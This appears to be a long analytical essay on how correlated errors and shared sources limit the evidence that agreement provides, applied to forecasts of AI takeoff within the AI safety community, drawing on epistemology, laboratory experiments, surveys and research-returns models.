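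The remedy is to ask the people who considered the argument and stayed away. Their estimates are also skewed by selection, but less so, and average about −1.3. Many of them won't count as outside judges because they read the same essays, but they can explain why they stayed away.

We can't tell which of these causes is at work by measuring agreement. Pilditch and colleagues point out that shared evidence, shared background and direct discussion can all produce the same correlation, yet have different effects when circumstances change. They also argue that the standard Bayesian tools for handling dependence, which work well for a few sources, can't represent people who talk to each other across a social network. So the effective number is at best a rough guide for a real community.

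Beliefs can also influence the outcome they predict. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention a bank run that happens because people predicted it, a case that most theories of group accuracy exclude. If AI companies race because they expect an intelligence explosion, their shared belief makes one more likely, whether or not their original reasons were good.

### Does a follower's agreement count?

Philosophers have debated a similar question about experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count the other experts on each side. His main counterexample to counting, like the LessWrong commenter's, is a guru with unquestioning followers. Because the followers hold the same beliefs as the guru, they are exactly as reliable, but a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

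The argument uses Bayes' rule. When expert X believes a claim and Y agrees, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by two ratios:

- the probability that X would believe the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false
- the probability that Y would agree with X if the claim were true, divided by the probability that Y would agree with X if it were false

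A blind follower always agrees, so the second ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who agrees with X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right.

Goldman accepts that someone who learned of a claim from X can meet this condition, for example by thinking of objections that X never considered and answering them. Still, the larger group is not always more credible, because a smaller one may be more reliable and more independent. In Goldman's example, creationists would not become more credible by outnumbering evolutionary scientists. Similarly, if we count by effective number at ρ = 0.6, two independent critics outweigh any number of equally accurate insiders.

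In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees with Goldman that siding with the larger group of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that agreement has to be independent to count as evidence. Coady argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out and answers a more detailed case that Jennifer Lackey made in 2013. Lackey distinguishes between people who rely on a source uncritically and people who assess its reliability and watch for signs of error. Critical followers add evidence by checking either the claim or the source's trustworthiness. Uncritical followers add nothing, but according to Lackey this is because they form beliefs irrationally. On this view, we don't need a separate rule that dependent opinions count for less.

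Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people tell a chicken's sex from the way it struts, and one person tells it from the way it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the one says "female", an observer should consider both equally likely, because once we know what one strut-watcher thinks, we know what all of them think.

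Barnett concludes that agreement adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty. Suppose two students, Chad and Beth, give the same exam answer, and Beth is right five times in six, or 83% of the time. If Chad copied her answer blindly, or checked it but would never have changed it, the answer is still 83% likely to be right. If he checked it and would have caught half of her mistakes, the figure rises to 91%. If he worked separately and is as good as Beth, it rises to 96%.

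Chad's agreement with Beth adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when she is right than when she is wrong, which is Goldman's condition again. It isn't enough for his agreement to be unpredictable. If Chad copies Beth's answer unless a die roll comes up six, we can't be sure they will agree, but we learn nothing new when they do.

Agreement between two judges can also be stronger evidence than it would be if they were independent. If Beth and Chad have complementary skills and rarely make the same mistake, an answer they both give is very likely to be right. So if someone who usually finds fault with the community's arguments accepts one, that should count as strong evidence for it.

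### Reading the same essays critically

Much of the dispute disappears for a community that reads the same essays and checks them, because Goldman, Lackey and Barnett would all count a reader's agreement as evidence if that reader might have rejected a bad essay. It is harder to say how much evidence the twentieth such reader adds.

Suppose a widely read essay argues that a fast takeoff is imminent, and such essays are right five times in six. Twenty careful readers approve of it, and each would have caught half of all possible mistakes. If each would catch a different, random half, at least one of them would almost certainly have noticed any mistake, so their approval makes the essay's conclusion nearly certain. If they would all catch the same half, the first approval raises the probability that the essay is right from 83% to 91%, and the other nineteen add nothing.

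Real readers are probably somewhere in between. An engineer and an economist will notice different gaps in an argument. But even careful reading won't reveal that a measurement the essay relies on was wrong, so for mistakes in the data the twenty readers are like Dietrich and List's jurors.

Approval is also evidence only if we would have heard about rejection. If readers who find a flaw tend to lose interest and leave, those who remain will approve whether or not the essay is sound. To apply Barnett's test, we can look at the community's past behaviour. If its members have often rejected prominent essays by authors they respect, their approval of this one is informative. If they almost never have, we could have predicted their approval before they read it.

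Lackey's second way of adding evidence, checking the source, has a similar limit. If someone examines an author's earlier forecasts and comes to trust the author, their trust is evidence that the author is reliable. But once we know about that trust, the person's agreement with the author's next essay adds no further evidence unless they also check the essay.

An outside judge can still make a large difference. Suppose the twenty readers have the same blind spots and the probability has stopped at 91%. An outsider who is right five times in six then investigates the question from separate evidence. The probability rises to 98% if the outsider agrees and falls to 67% if the outsider disagrees.

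## Experiments on groups that share information

The calculations so far take the correlation between people's errors as given. In a laboratory, researchers know the right answer and control what information each person sees, so they can observe how errors become correlated and whether people allow for the correlation.

### Following whoever chose first

Anderson and Holt published the classic experiment on information cascades in 1997. In a cascade, people follow earlier choices even when their own evidence points the other way. The experimenters secretly chose one of two urns. Two thirds of the balls in urn A were marked "a", and two thirds of those in urn B were marked "b". Six students took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Students who guessed correctly earned money.

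Suppose the first two students both say A. The third should then say A even after drawing a "b", because the two earlier guesses outweigh a single draw. Since the third would say A after any draw, the fourth learns nothing from that guess and faces the same choice. From then on everyone says A, and nobody's draw adds to what the group knows. The early guesses outweighed a single draw in this way in 56 rounds, and a cascade formed in 41 of them.

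If everybody reasons like this, and follows their own draw when the evidence is evenly balanced, a long line of people will end up in a cascade on the wrong urn 20% of the time. If 21 people voted according to their own draws, the majority would be wrong only 6% of the time. By Goldman's test, everyone who joins the cascade is a follower whose agreement adds no evidence, even though each of them has reasoned correctly.

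Cascades arise because people see other people's choices but not the evidence behind them. An employee who watches two colleagues resign in protest, without learning what they knew, is in the third student's position. Someone who reads a forecast together with its reasoning has more information to judge from.

Researchers dispute whether people in these experiments reason this way. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated an expanded version of the experiment with 227 people and concluded that fewer than 10% could make the necessary deductions. The others may follow the majority or trust their own draw. Trusting one's own draw makes a person somewhat less accurate, but it helps everyone who chooses later because each such choice reveals new evidence.

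### Seeing other people's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied numerical estimates instead of choices. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for coming close. Between rounds they saw the group's average, all twelve estimates, or nothing.

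When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates became more similar and they grew more confident, but the group's average didn't become significantly more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range. Someone who consulted the group afterwards would have seen twelve similar answers and might have mistaken them for a reliable result.

Some of that confidence was justified. The members' average squared error always equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the members' estimates. If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. So the students were right to listen to each other, but it would be a mistake to treat their twelve final answers as twelve independent confirmations.

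The groups also shared an error before anyone saw the other estimates. The typical first estimate was too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%, and exchanging estimates did little to correct that. Language models behave similarly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had teams of copies of the same model estimate quantities and then debate them. Three rounds of debate cut the spread of estimates within teams by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

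Convergence reduces the unilateralist's curse if the group's average estimate has the correct sign. For five agents with independent errors and a step with V\* = −1, moving each estimate halfway towards the group's average reduces the chance that at least one agent acts from 58% to about 20%. But if the agents share a bias of 1.5, the same movement raises the share who favour the step from 69% to 79%.

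Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, had 1,360 people estimate quantities such as the calories in food. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of two kinds of online network. Exchanging estimates made the group's average more accurate in decentralised networks, where everyone had similar influence. It tended to make the average less accurate in centralised networks, where one person had far more influence than the rest.

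The decentralised groups improved because people who were already close to the truth changed their estimates less. Suppose three people guess that a 100-calorie snack has 100, 110 and 180 calories. Their average is 130. If the first two keep their guesses and the third moves halfway to the average, to 155, the new average is about 122. In a centralised network, the group mostly moves towards the central person's estimate, which may be wrong.

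The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The average error in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment fell slightly, and with only 24 groups per condition they could easily have missed a modest improvement. But network structure can't be the whole explanation, because no student in Zurich had a privileged position in the network either. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* attributes some of the conflicting results in this field to how people's estimates are distributed before they influence each other.

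A lot therefore depends on whether a few people have most of the influence in the AI safety community, which is a question to answer with surveys.

### Counting one source several times

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people notice when several reports share a source. Treating such reports as separate evidence is called correlation neglect. In their experiment, four computers, A to D, each produced a noisy estimate of an unknown number. Participants saw A's estimate and three reports, which averaged A's estimate with B's, C's and D's respectively. They knew how the reports were produced.

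The best guess is the average of the four original estimates. Participants could recover B's estimate by doubling the report that contained it and subtracting A's, and could do the same for C and D. Someone who averages the four visible numbers gives A's estimate a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. In one task where the true number was 10,000, the original estimates averaged 7,232 and the visible numbers 4,888.

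Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for correcting fully, to 1, for not correcting at all. The median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw the overlapping reports, and 0.05 among 47 others who saw the original estimates. Tripling the payments barely changed this, and people didn't improve over ten tasks. A market didn't help either, with a median of 0.69 among 144 people who took part in one. Individual scores were widely split. In a model with two types of people, about 17% corrected almost completely and the rest hardly did.

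Yet most participants had the necessary mathematical skills. When the researchers simplified the task, the median fell to 0.00, and drawing attention to the overlap also had a large effect. People seem to neglect correlation mainly because they don't think of it.

Readers of AI forecasts have a harder task than the participants did. Someone who reads five essays that all rely on METR's estimate has to work out how much weight each author gave it, because none of them state it. If readers behave like the participants, most won't try to do this unless prompted, and will end up overconfident.

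### When any one person can decide

There seems to be no published experiment that tests the unilateralist's curse directly. The nearest tests concern juries and auctions.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave members of small groups private hints that were right 70% of the time, then had them vote on a question equivalent to whether a defendant was guilty. Under one rule, the group convicted only if everybody voted to convict. Any member could therefore force an acquittal alone, just as any of the five employees can publish alone.

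Feddersen and Pesendorfer's reasoning about being decisive implies that a juror with a hint of innocence should still vote to convict 31% of the time in a group of three and 65% of the time in a group of six. Many participants did vote against their own hint. So people hold back to some extent when any one of them can decide the outcome, while the agents in the standard model never do. The theory predicted the groups' decisions less well. It implies that requiring unanimity leads to more wrongful convictions than majority rule, but the experiment found fewer.

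Auction experiments are less encouraging. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) had business students bid in 48 auctions for items such as jars of coins, each worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. A shared error towards caution therefore doesn't protect a group whose members disagree widely.

Experience helps bidders avoid the winner's curse, but only up to a point. Kagel and Levin (1986) found that experienced bidders made a profit in groups of three or four but lost money in groups of six or seven, apparently because they didn't become cautious enough as the number of rivals grew. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) found that oil companies bidding for offshore drilling rights in the United States allowed for the winner's curse. Those companies had specialists, large sums at stake and the results of many earlier auctions to learn from, whereas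 someone deciding whether to leak documents about an imminent takeoff will probably make that decision only once.

### Language models as a shared source

People who never read the same essays can still share errors if they consult similar AI systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies built them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges of which of two responses was better. The errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent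 judges. Ten less accurate judges, made from five open-weight models, were equivalent to about 3.5. Correlations between pairs can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems (only 17 problems), while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

Five employees might each adopt a different leading model's view of whether to publish. In Chen's data, a correlation of 0.53 between right-or-wrong answers corresponds to about 0.78 on the scale of the shared-error model. At that level, with V\* = −1, at least one of the five acts about a third of the time instead of 58%. But the majority of a very large group is wrong 13% of the time, hardly better than a single judge's 16%. Asking a second model is therefore a poor substitute for asking an outside judge who hasn't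 consulted the same models. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect a similar problem in safety research. AI research agents that share weights and training data may make more correlated mistakes than human researchers, so much of their work could reach the same wrong conclusion that a system is safe.

### From quick answers to an open forecast

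These experiments are good evidence that people converge without learning much and overlook shared sources. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the shared error in a forecast of AI takeoff. Lorenz and colleagues could measure the shared error in their participants' estimates because they knew how many murders Switzerland had recorded. They suggest that herding is stronger on questions without a known answer, but they didn't test this.

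The experiments also leave out most of what a real community does. The Zurich students exchanged only numbers, while members of the AI safety community exchange data and arguments over years and have time to find out where a forecast came from. They can therefore correct a shared error in ways the students could not, though a persuasive bad argument can also spread in that time. Researchers assign people to groups at random, whereas people join the AI safety community partly because of what they already believe.

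*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports experiments in which people answered questions anonymously and could revise their answers after learning about other people's. The groups' performance depended strongly on how "tricky" the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. Becker and colleagues' decentralised groups improved because the more accurate people were harder to sway, but on a tricky question the people who are hardest to sway may be the ones who are wrong. An experimenter can identify tricky questions afterwards, but nobody yet knows whether a fast takeoff is a tricky question in this sense.

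A single event provides little evidence of shared error, even after the outcome is known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older language models on 568 resolved yes-or-no forecasts and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so the same outcome entered all three models' errors. If half the questions resolve "yes", two forecasters who guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, would have an error correlation of 0.86 without sharing any information. Similarly, if a fast takeoff happens, everyone who gave it a 20% chance will have missed by 80 points, whether or not they copied each other.

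A community can measure some of the dependence among its members' forecasts before the outcome is known. Members could write down their forecasts and main sources before seeing anyone else's, and again after discussion. Comparing the two sets of forecasts would show how much of their agreement came from discussion, and the lists of sources would show how much of the rest might come from reading the same things.

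## Surveys of how alike AI safety views are, and whom people defer to

The most direct evidence on who influences the AI safety community is a small survey from October 2022. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports whom 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum said they deferred to on AI timelines. The community holds much of its debate on these two websites. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, usually roughly human ability. Deferring means holding a belief because someone else holds it, without having checked the reasons.

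Each person named a first, second and third choice. They could name themselves if they relied on an independent impression, which is what they would believe from assessing the arguments themselves, before adjusting for what others think.

Respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with about twice as many mentions as anyone below these four. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order a little but not the overall pattern.

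Clarke sorted those five people into three clusters. Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano are in one, named after Open Philanthropy, because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments and so are not separate sources. Yudkowsky is in another with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded, and Kokotajlo is in a third by himself. Clarke adds that other groupings would also be reasonable.

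The survey recorded ranks but not weights, which makes a large difference to the error correlation ρ. Suppose two people both name Cotra first. Each averages Cotra's forecast with a judgment of their own that is equally accurate and has an independent error. If both give Cotra's forecast a weight of w, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = w² / (w² + (1−w)²)

ρ is about 0.3 at a weight of 40% and about 0.99 at 90%, but both pairs of people would have given the same answer in the survey.

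The respondents also chose to take part, and people with views of their own may have been more likely to do so. One commenter suggested that having an independent view carries prestige, so the survey recorded whom people claim to defer to, not whom they actually defer to. Another suspected that some of the people named less often themselves defer to people in the main clusters. Both effects would hide deference. The second commenter had, however, expected less variety in the answers than the survey found.

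It is also unclear how much someone must check a view they took from others before it counts as an independent impression. A forecaster commenting on *broad timelines* tries to give probabilities that leave out deference, but finds this hard because their views come from talking to many different people.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, and the sources that mattered in 2022 may matter less now. The closest recent work covers what people believe rather than where they got their beliefs. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, put the same questions to forum users and to a panel of 14 alignment researchers. They note that people they talked to had very different ideas of where the community stands. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) used interviews with 17 experts because many of the field's ideas are unpublished and exist only in people's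 heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces. A survey of what people read would miss the influence of these unpublished ideas.

### Fifty-nine people at a summit

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leading figures working on the risks of human extinction and similar catastrophes. In February 2026, one of its organisers asked attendees when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers, and 48 of them answered an optional question about when there would be a 25% chance of AGI having arrived.

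| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AGI is 25% likely | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |
| Year by which AGI is 50% likely | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

The attendees largely agreed about when AGI would arrive but disagreed about how dangerous it would be. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Attendees also disagreed about how well alignment work is going, and about whether having AI systems do alignment research is a strategy or just a hope.

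That is hard to reconcile with a single worldview. In the earlier example, a drastic step was worth +4 if a fast takeoff was about to begin and −2 if not. If people's probabilities of an imminent fast takeoff varied as much as these risk estimates, a quarter of them would value the step at +1 or more and another quarter at about −1.2 or less. Such a group would be closer to the standard model of the unilateralist's curse than to a single actor.

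Part of the variation comes from the wording, though. One attendee put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that disempowerment might not be bad. Another counted an outcome as disempowerment only if few or none of our values survived. So two people with the same expectations could have given very different numbers.

### Who was in the room

When the results appeared, a critic named Jan objected that the organisers had produced an echo chamber. According to Jan, they had invited people partly for agreeing with a certain set of ideas, given them memos by some of the most central proponents of those ideas, then polled them and presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. Jan guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

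Ollie Rodriguez, who ran the survey, largely accepted the point about invitations but thought Jan overstated the influence of the memos. The organisers recommended some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Rodriguez also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos, though he didn't have full data on this.

The objection is strongest on priorities. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, a cause that several popular memos promoted. The objection is weaker on AGI dates, since Jan didn't suggest that the memos pushed a particular year.

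Selection could still have narrowed the range of dates because, as another commenter pointed out, someone who thinks AGI is far away has less reason to make a career of AI safety. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the middle half of answers about full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. But those researchers answered a more demanding question more than two years earlier, and AI has advanced a lot since, so selection can't explain all of the difference.

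Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that the field contains several intellectual clusters besides the one Jan had in mind:

- MIRI
- Pause AI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI
- academic machine learning
- people who study safety as a problem of many interacting agents and of politics, among whom Ngo counts himself and Jan
- Anthropic, where people tend to be more favourable to racing ahead

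An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five clusters were decently represented. Ngo was more concerned about whether the organisers had invited each cluster's strongest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the Summit would get a medium score on that.

The number of clusters limits how much evidence agreement provides. If errors have a correlation of 0.6 within each cluster, a single cluster counts as at most 1.7 independent judges. Five equally large clusters would count as up to 8.3 if errors in different clusters were uncorrelated, but only up to 2.8 if those errors had a correlation of 0.3. Some correlation between clusters seems likely, because many prominent researchers, not only those at MIRI, first became interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's writing.

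### Company researchers and academics

Predicted dates for AGI indicate little about takeoff speed, but one set of interviews is more relevant. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other businesses or nonprofits.

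Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. But 16 of the interviews included doubts about explosive growth, for example because computing power or data might run short.

Opinions about the path to automated AI research differed by employer. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path through gradual improvements to current systems. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with the rare ideas that change a field. People who had left the companies held mixed views.

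Both sides had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change that people could observe.

Interviewees generally said that their colleagues thought as they did. Field and colleagues didn't interview whole teams, so they couldn't check this, but the interviewees gave several reasons why it might be true.

Researchers at AI companies share evidence that outsiders lack. One described watching AI improve for years while each argument for why progress would stop turned out to be false. Managers encourage discussion of self-improving AI, and interviewees said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies answerable to investors have a reason to exaggerate.

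Academics described pressure in the opposite direction. Decades of broken promises about AI have made universities wary, and peer review rewards criticism. One PhD student said anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. A company researcher had the impression that academics feared losing funding over it.

So we can't assume that academics are outside judges who err independently. If universities reward scepticism, ten sceptical professors may share an error, just as ten company researchers may. Some academics had also given the question little thought, so they may not be competent to judge it. Another PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

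The interviews also contain a small example of a shared source. In four of them, researchers brought up the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, a measure that METR had introduced about five months earlier. One company researcher assumed, for planning purposes, that this length would keep doubling every four months. That assumption may be sensible, but if the trend changes, everyone who makes it will be wrong at the same time.

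These findings come from a small and unusual sample. The researchers invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations, although the researchers had asked for people who might disagree. They also asked participants about *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and others' scenario of a very fast takeoff, and described it to anyone who didn't know it, which may have made the answers more alike. One author developed the categories for sorting the answers, and the AI system Claude then sorted people into the categories used to compare employers. That comparison covers only seven company researchers and nine academics, so the pattern is plausible, but we can't use it to estimate how large the difference is in general.

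### How people join the community

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* warns that people in the field may mistake groupthink for truth. It describes a field in which the same few channels supply money, training, jobs and readers. Many donors have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder.

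People in AI safety often live and work close together, in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Many publish on LessWrong, or on the more selective Alignment Forum, where newcomers must win the trust of existing members. One researcher hiring for a new team said it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger.

METR shows how close the connections can be. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and it hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. Christiano was later among those who revised their forecasts because of METR's 2026 estimate. These ties may make METR better informed about the companies, but they also make it less independent.

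Closeness also has benefits. Researchers who know each other can discuss problems in detail and share results quickly, which matters in a field where three months is a long time. The article in Transformer argues that closeness also reduces outside scrutiny and concentrates research on a few ideas.

A survey of 111 AI experts gives some idea of how different the community's opinions are from those of other researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the average ratings:

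| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

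Only about ten of the 111 were safety researchers, and most of them had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, so their ratings may partly reflect whom the fellowship admits. The groups also hardly differed on self-preservation, a central idea in arguments about AI risk.

Field found that the people least worried about AI were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Reading the arguments may have convinced people. If so, and if the arguments are good, the safety researchers' agreement is a sign of knowledge. But people who were already worried may have been more likely to read the arguments, which would make the agreement a sign of selection. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, but following a group of new students for several years could, if researchers recorded the students' opinions before they had read anything and kept surveying those who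 lost interest.

### From similar answers to an estimate of ρ

None of these studies measured ρ. To see what is missing, let s be the standard deviation of the answers within a group, and σ the standard deviation of one person's total error. In the shared-error model, only individual errors spread the answers out, so

s² = (1−ρ)σ², and therefore ρ = 1 − s²/σ²

A survey measures the standard deviation of people's answers, s, but not that of their errors, σ. The middle half of the AGI dates given at the Summit covered five years, so s is about 3.7 years if the dates are normally distributed. If σ is 4 years, the correlation between the attendees' errors, ρ, is about 0.1 and they agree mostly because they are all fairly accurate, but if σ is 12 years, ρ is about 0.9 and they agree mostly because they share a mistake.

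If people are good judges of their own uncertainty, we can use that uncertainty in place of σ. The attendees' median answers for a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI were three years apart, which implies a σ of about 4.4 years and a ρ of about 0.3. It is also reasonable to use their average answers, which were 4.3 years apart and imply a σ of 6.4 years and a ρ of almost 0.7.

Both figures are probably too low. Many forecasters think AGI might take far longer than their median date, and a normal distribution fitted to the early half of their forecast doesn't capture this. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence was 2027 to 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2028 to 2165. If the Summit's attendees were that uncertain about AGI, ρ would be close to 1.

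Much of the error that forecasters share might not come from shared sources. For example, a war over Taiwan could delay AI by years and make everyone's forecast wrong, however widely they had read and whether or not they had heard of LessWrong.

To separate bad luck from the effects of belonging to one community, researchers would need forecasts by insiders and outsiders on many questions with known outcomes, such as how long a task AI agents will be able to complete by a given date. Suppose the average correlation between the errors of two insiders is 0.7, and between those of an insider and an outsider it is 0.5. Events that surprised everybody would raise both figures, so if insiders and outsiders are about equally accurate, the difference of 0.2 roughly measures what insiders share only with one another. Applying that figure to a fast takeoff would still take some judgment, because a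 fast takeoff is much less like anything forecasters have seen before.

The questions would also have to be about takeoff speed rather than AGI dates. The Summit's AGI dates are an especially poor guide to speed because its definition of AGI includes physical work. Several attendees gave later dates because they expected robots to lag, so they could expect an intelligence explosion to be over before AGI arrives.

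A better survey would ask people how many months they expect to pass between two clearly defined levels of AI research ability, and how sure they are. It would also ask which sources changed their answer and by how much, which the 2022 survey left out. It would include people from all five of Ngo's clusters and people who once took the arguments seriously but then left the field.

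## Forecasts of fast takeoff, and how insiders and outsiders have fared

If people agree about a fast takeoff because they share good evidence, it should be possible to identify that evidence and say how much there is. Most of it concerns whether AI research would keep speeding up once AI systems did all of it, and whether AI progress has already begun to accelerate.

### The returns to research effort

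Chan and colleagues approach the first question with a model of software quality, A, meaning how capable and efficient AI systems are on a fixed stock of hardware. In the model, A grows according to

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. Chan and colleagues assume that once AI systems do all the research, better software means a larger workforce, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

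The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more than enough labour to make up for the harder problems, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at the same pace. If r is below 1, progress slows.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On average λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. With these values, doubling software quality multiplies the output of research by about 2.6 while making the problems about twice as hard. Progress becomes 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and calculate that nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

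The result is very sensitive to r. The table below varies only λ, with β fixed at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 8 years | 0.2 times |
| 1 | 3.4 years | the same |
| 1.2 | 2.1 years | 3.5 times |
| 1.4 | 1.4 years | 11 times |
| 1.9 | 10 months | 290 times |

Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for r go down to 0.73 in one subfield and 0.38 in another. The interval for the third subfield is entirely above 1.

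The three estimates may also share errors. All three measure research labour by counting the people who published papers, and all three come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly. If extra hardware produced some of the progress attributed to researchers, all three estimates are too high, and averaging them won't correct this. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem but also give reasons why r could be higher. One is that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

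### What could hold an explosion back

Researchers test ideas with experiments that use a lot of computing power. On the limited data available, a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether the experiments must grow this way. Small experiments can mislead researchers about what works at large scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones and may get better at it.

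A related objection is that some inventions bring large gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design saves 10% in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. In the past, growing computing power kept increasing the benefit of such inventions. With a fixed stock of hardware, that increase would stop, and r would be lower than history suggests. Davidson, who is one of Chan's co-authors, accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. This is a guess, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle it.

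Data could also run short. The amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research also gives quick feedback, but progress in fields such as biology may depend on slow laboratory work.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a reason to take this obstacle seriously. Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, doubling every 13 months.

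The 4.5-month figure in Chan and colleagues' calculation comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts models' results on many tests onto one scale. If the first doubling took 13 months instead, progress would take about four years to become ten times as fast. But Patel and Han's models were tiny by industry standards and used no company secrets, so their figure probably understates progress at the leading companies.

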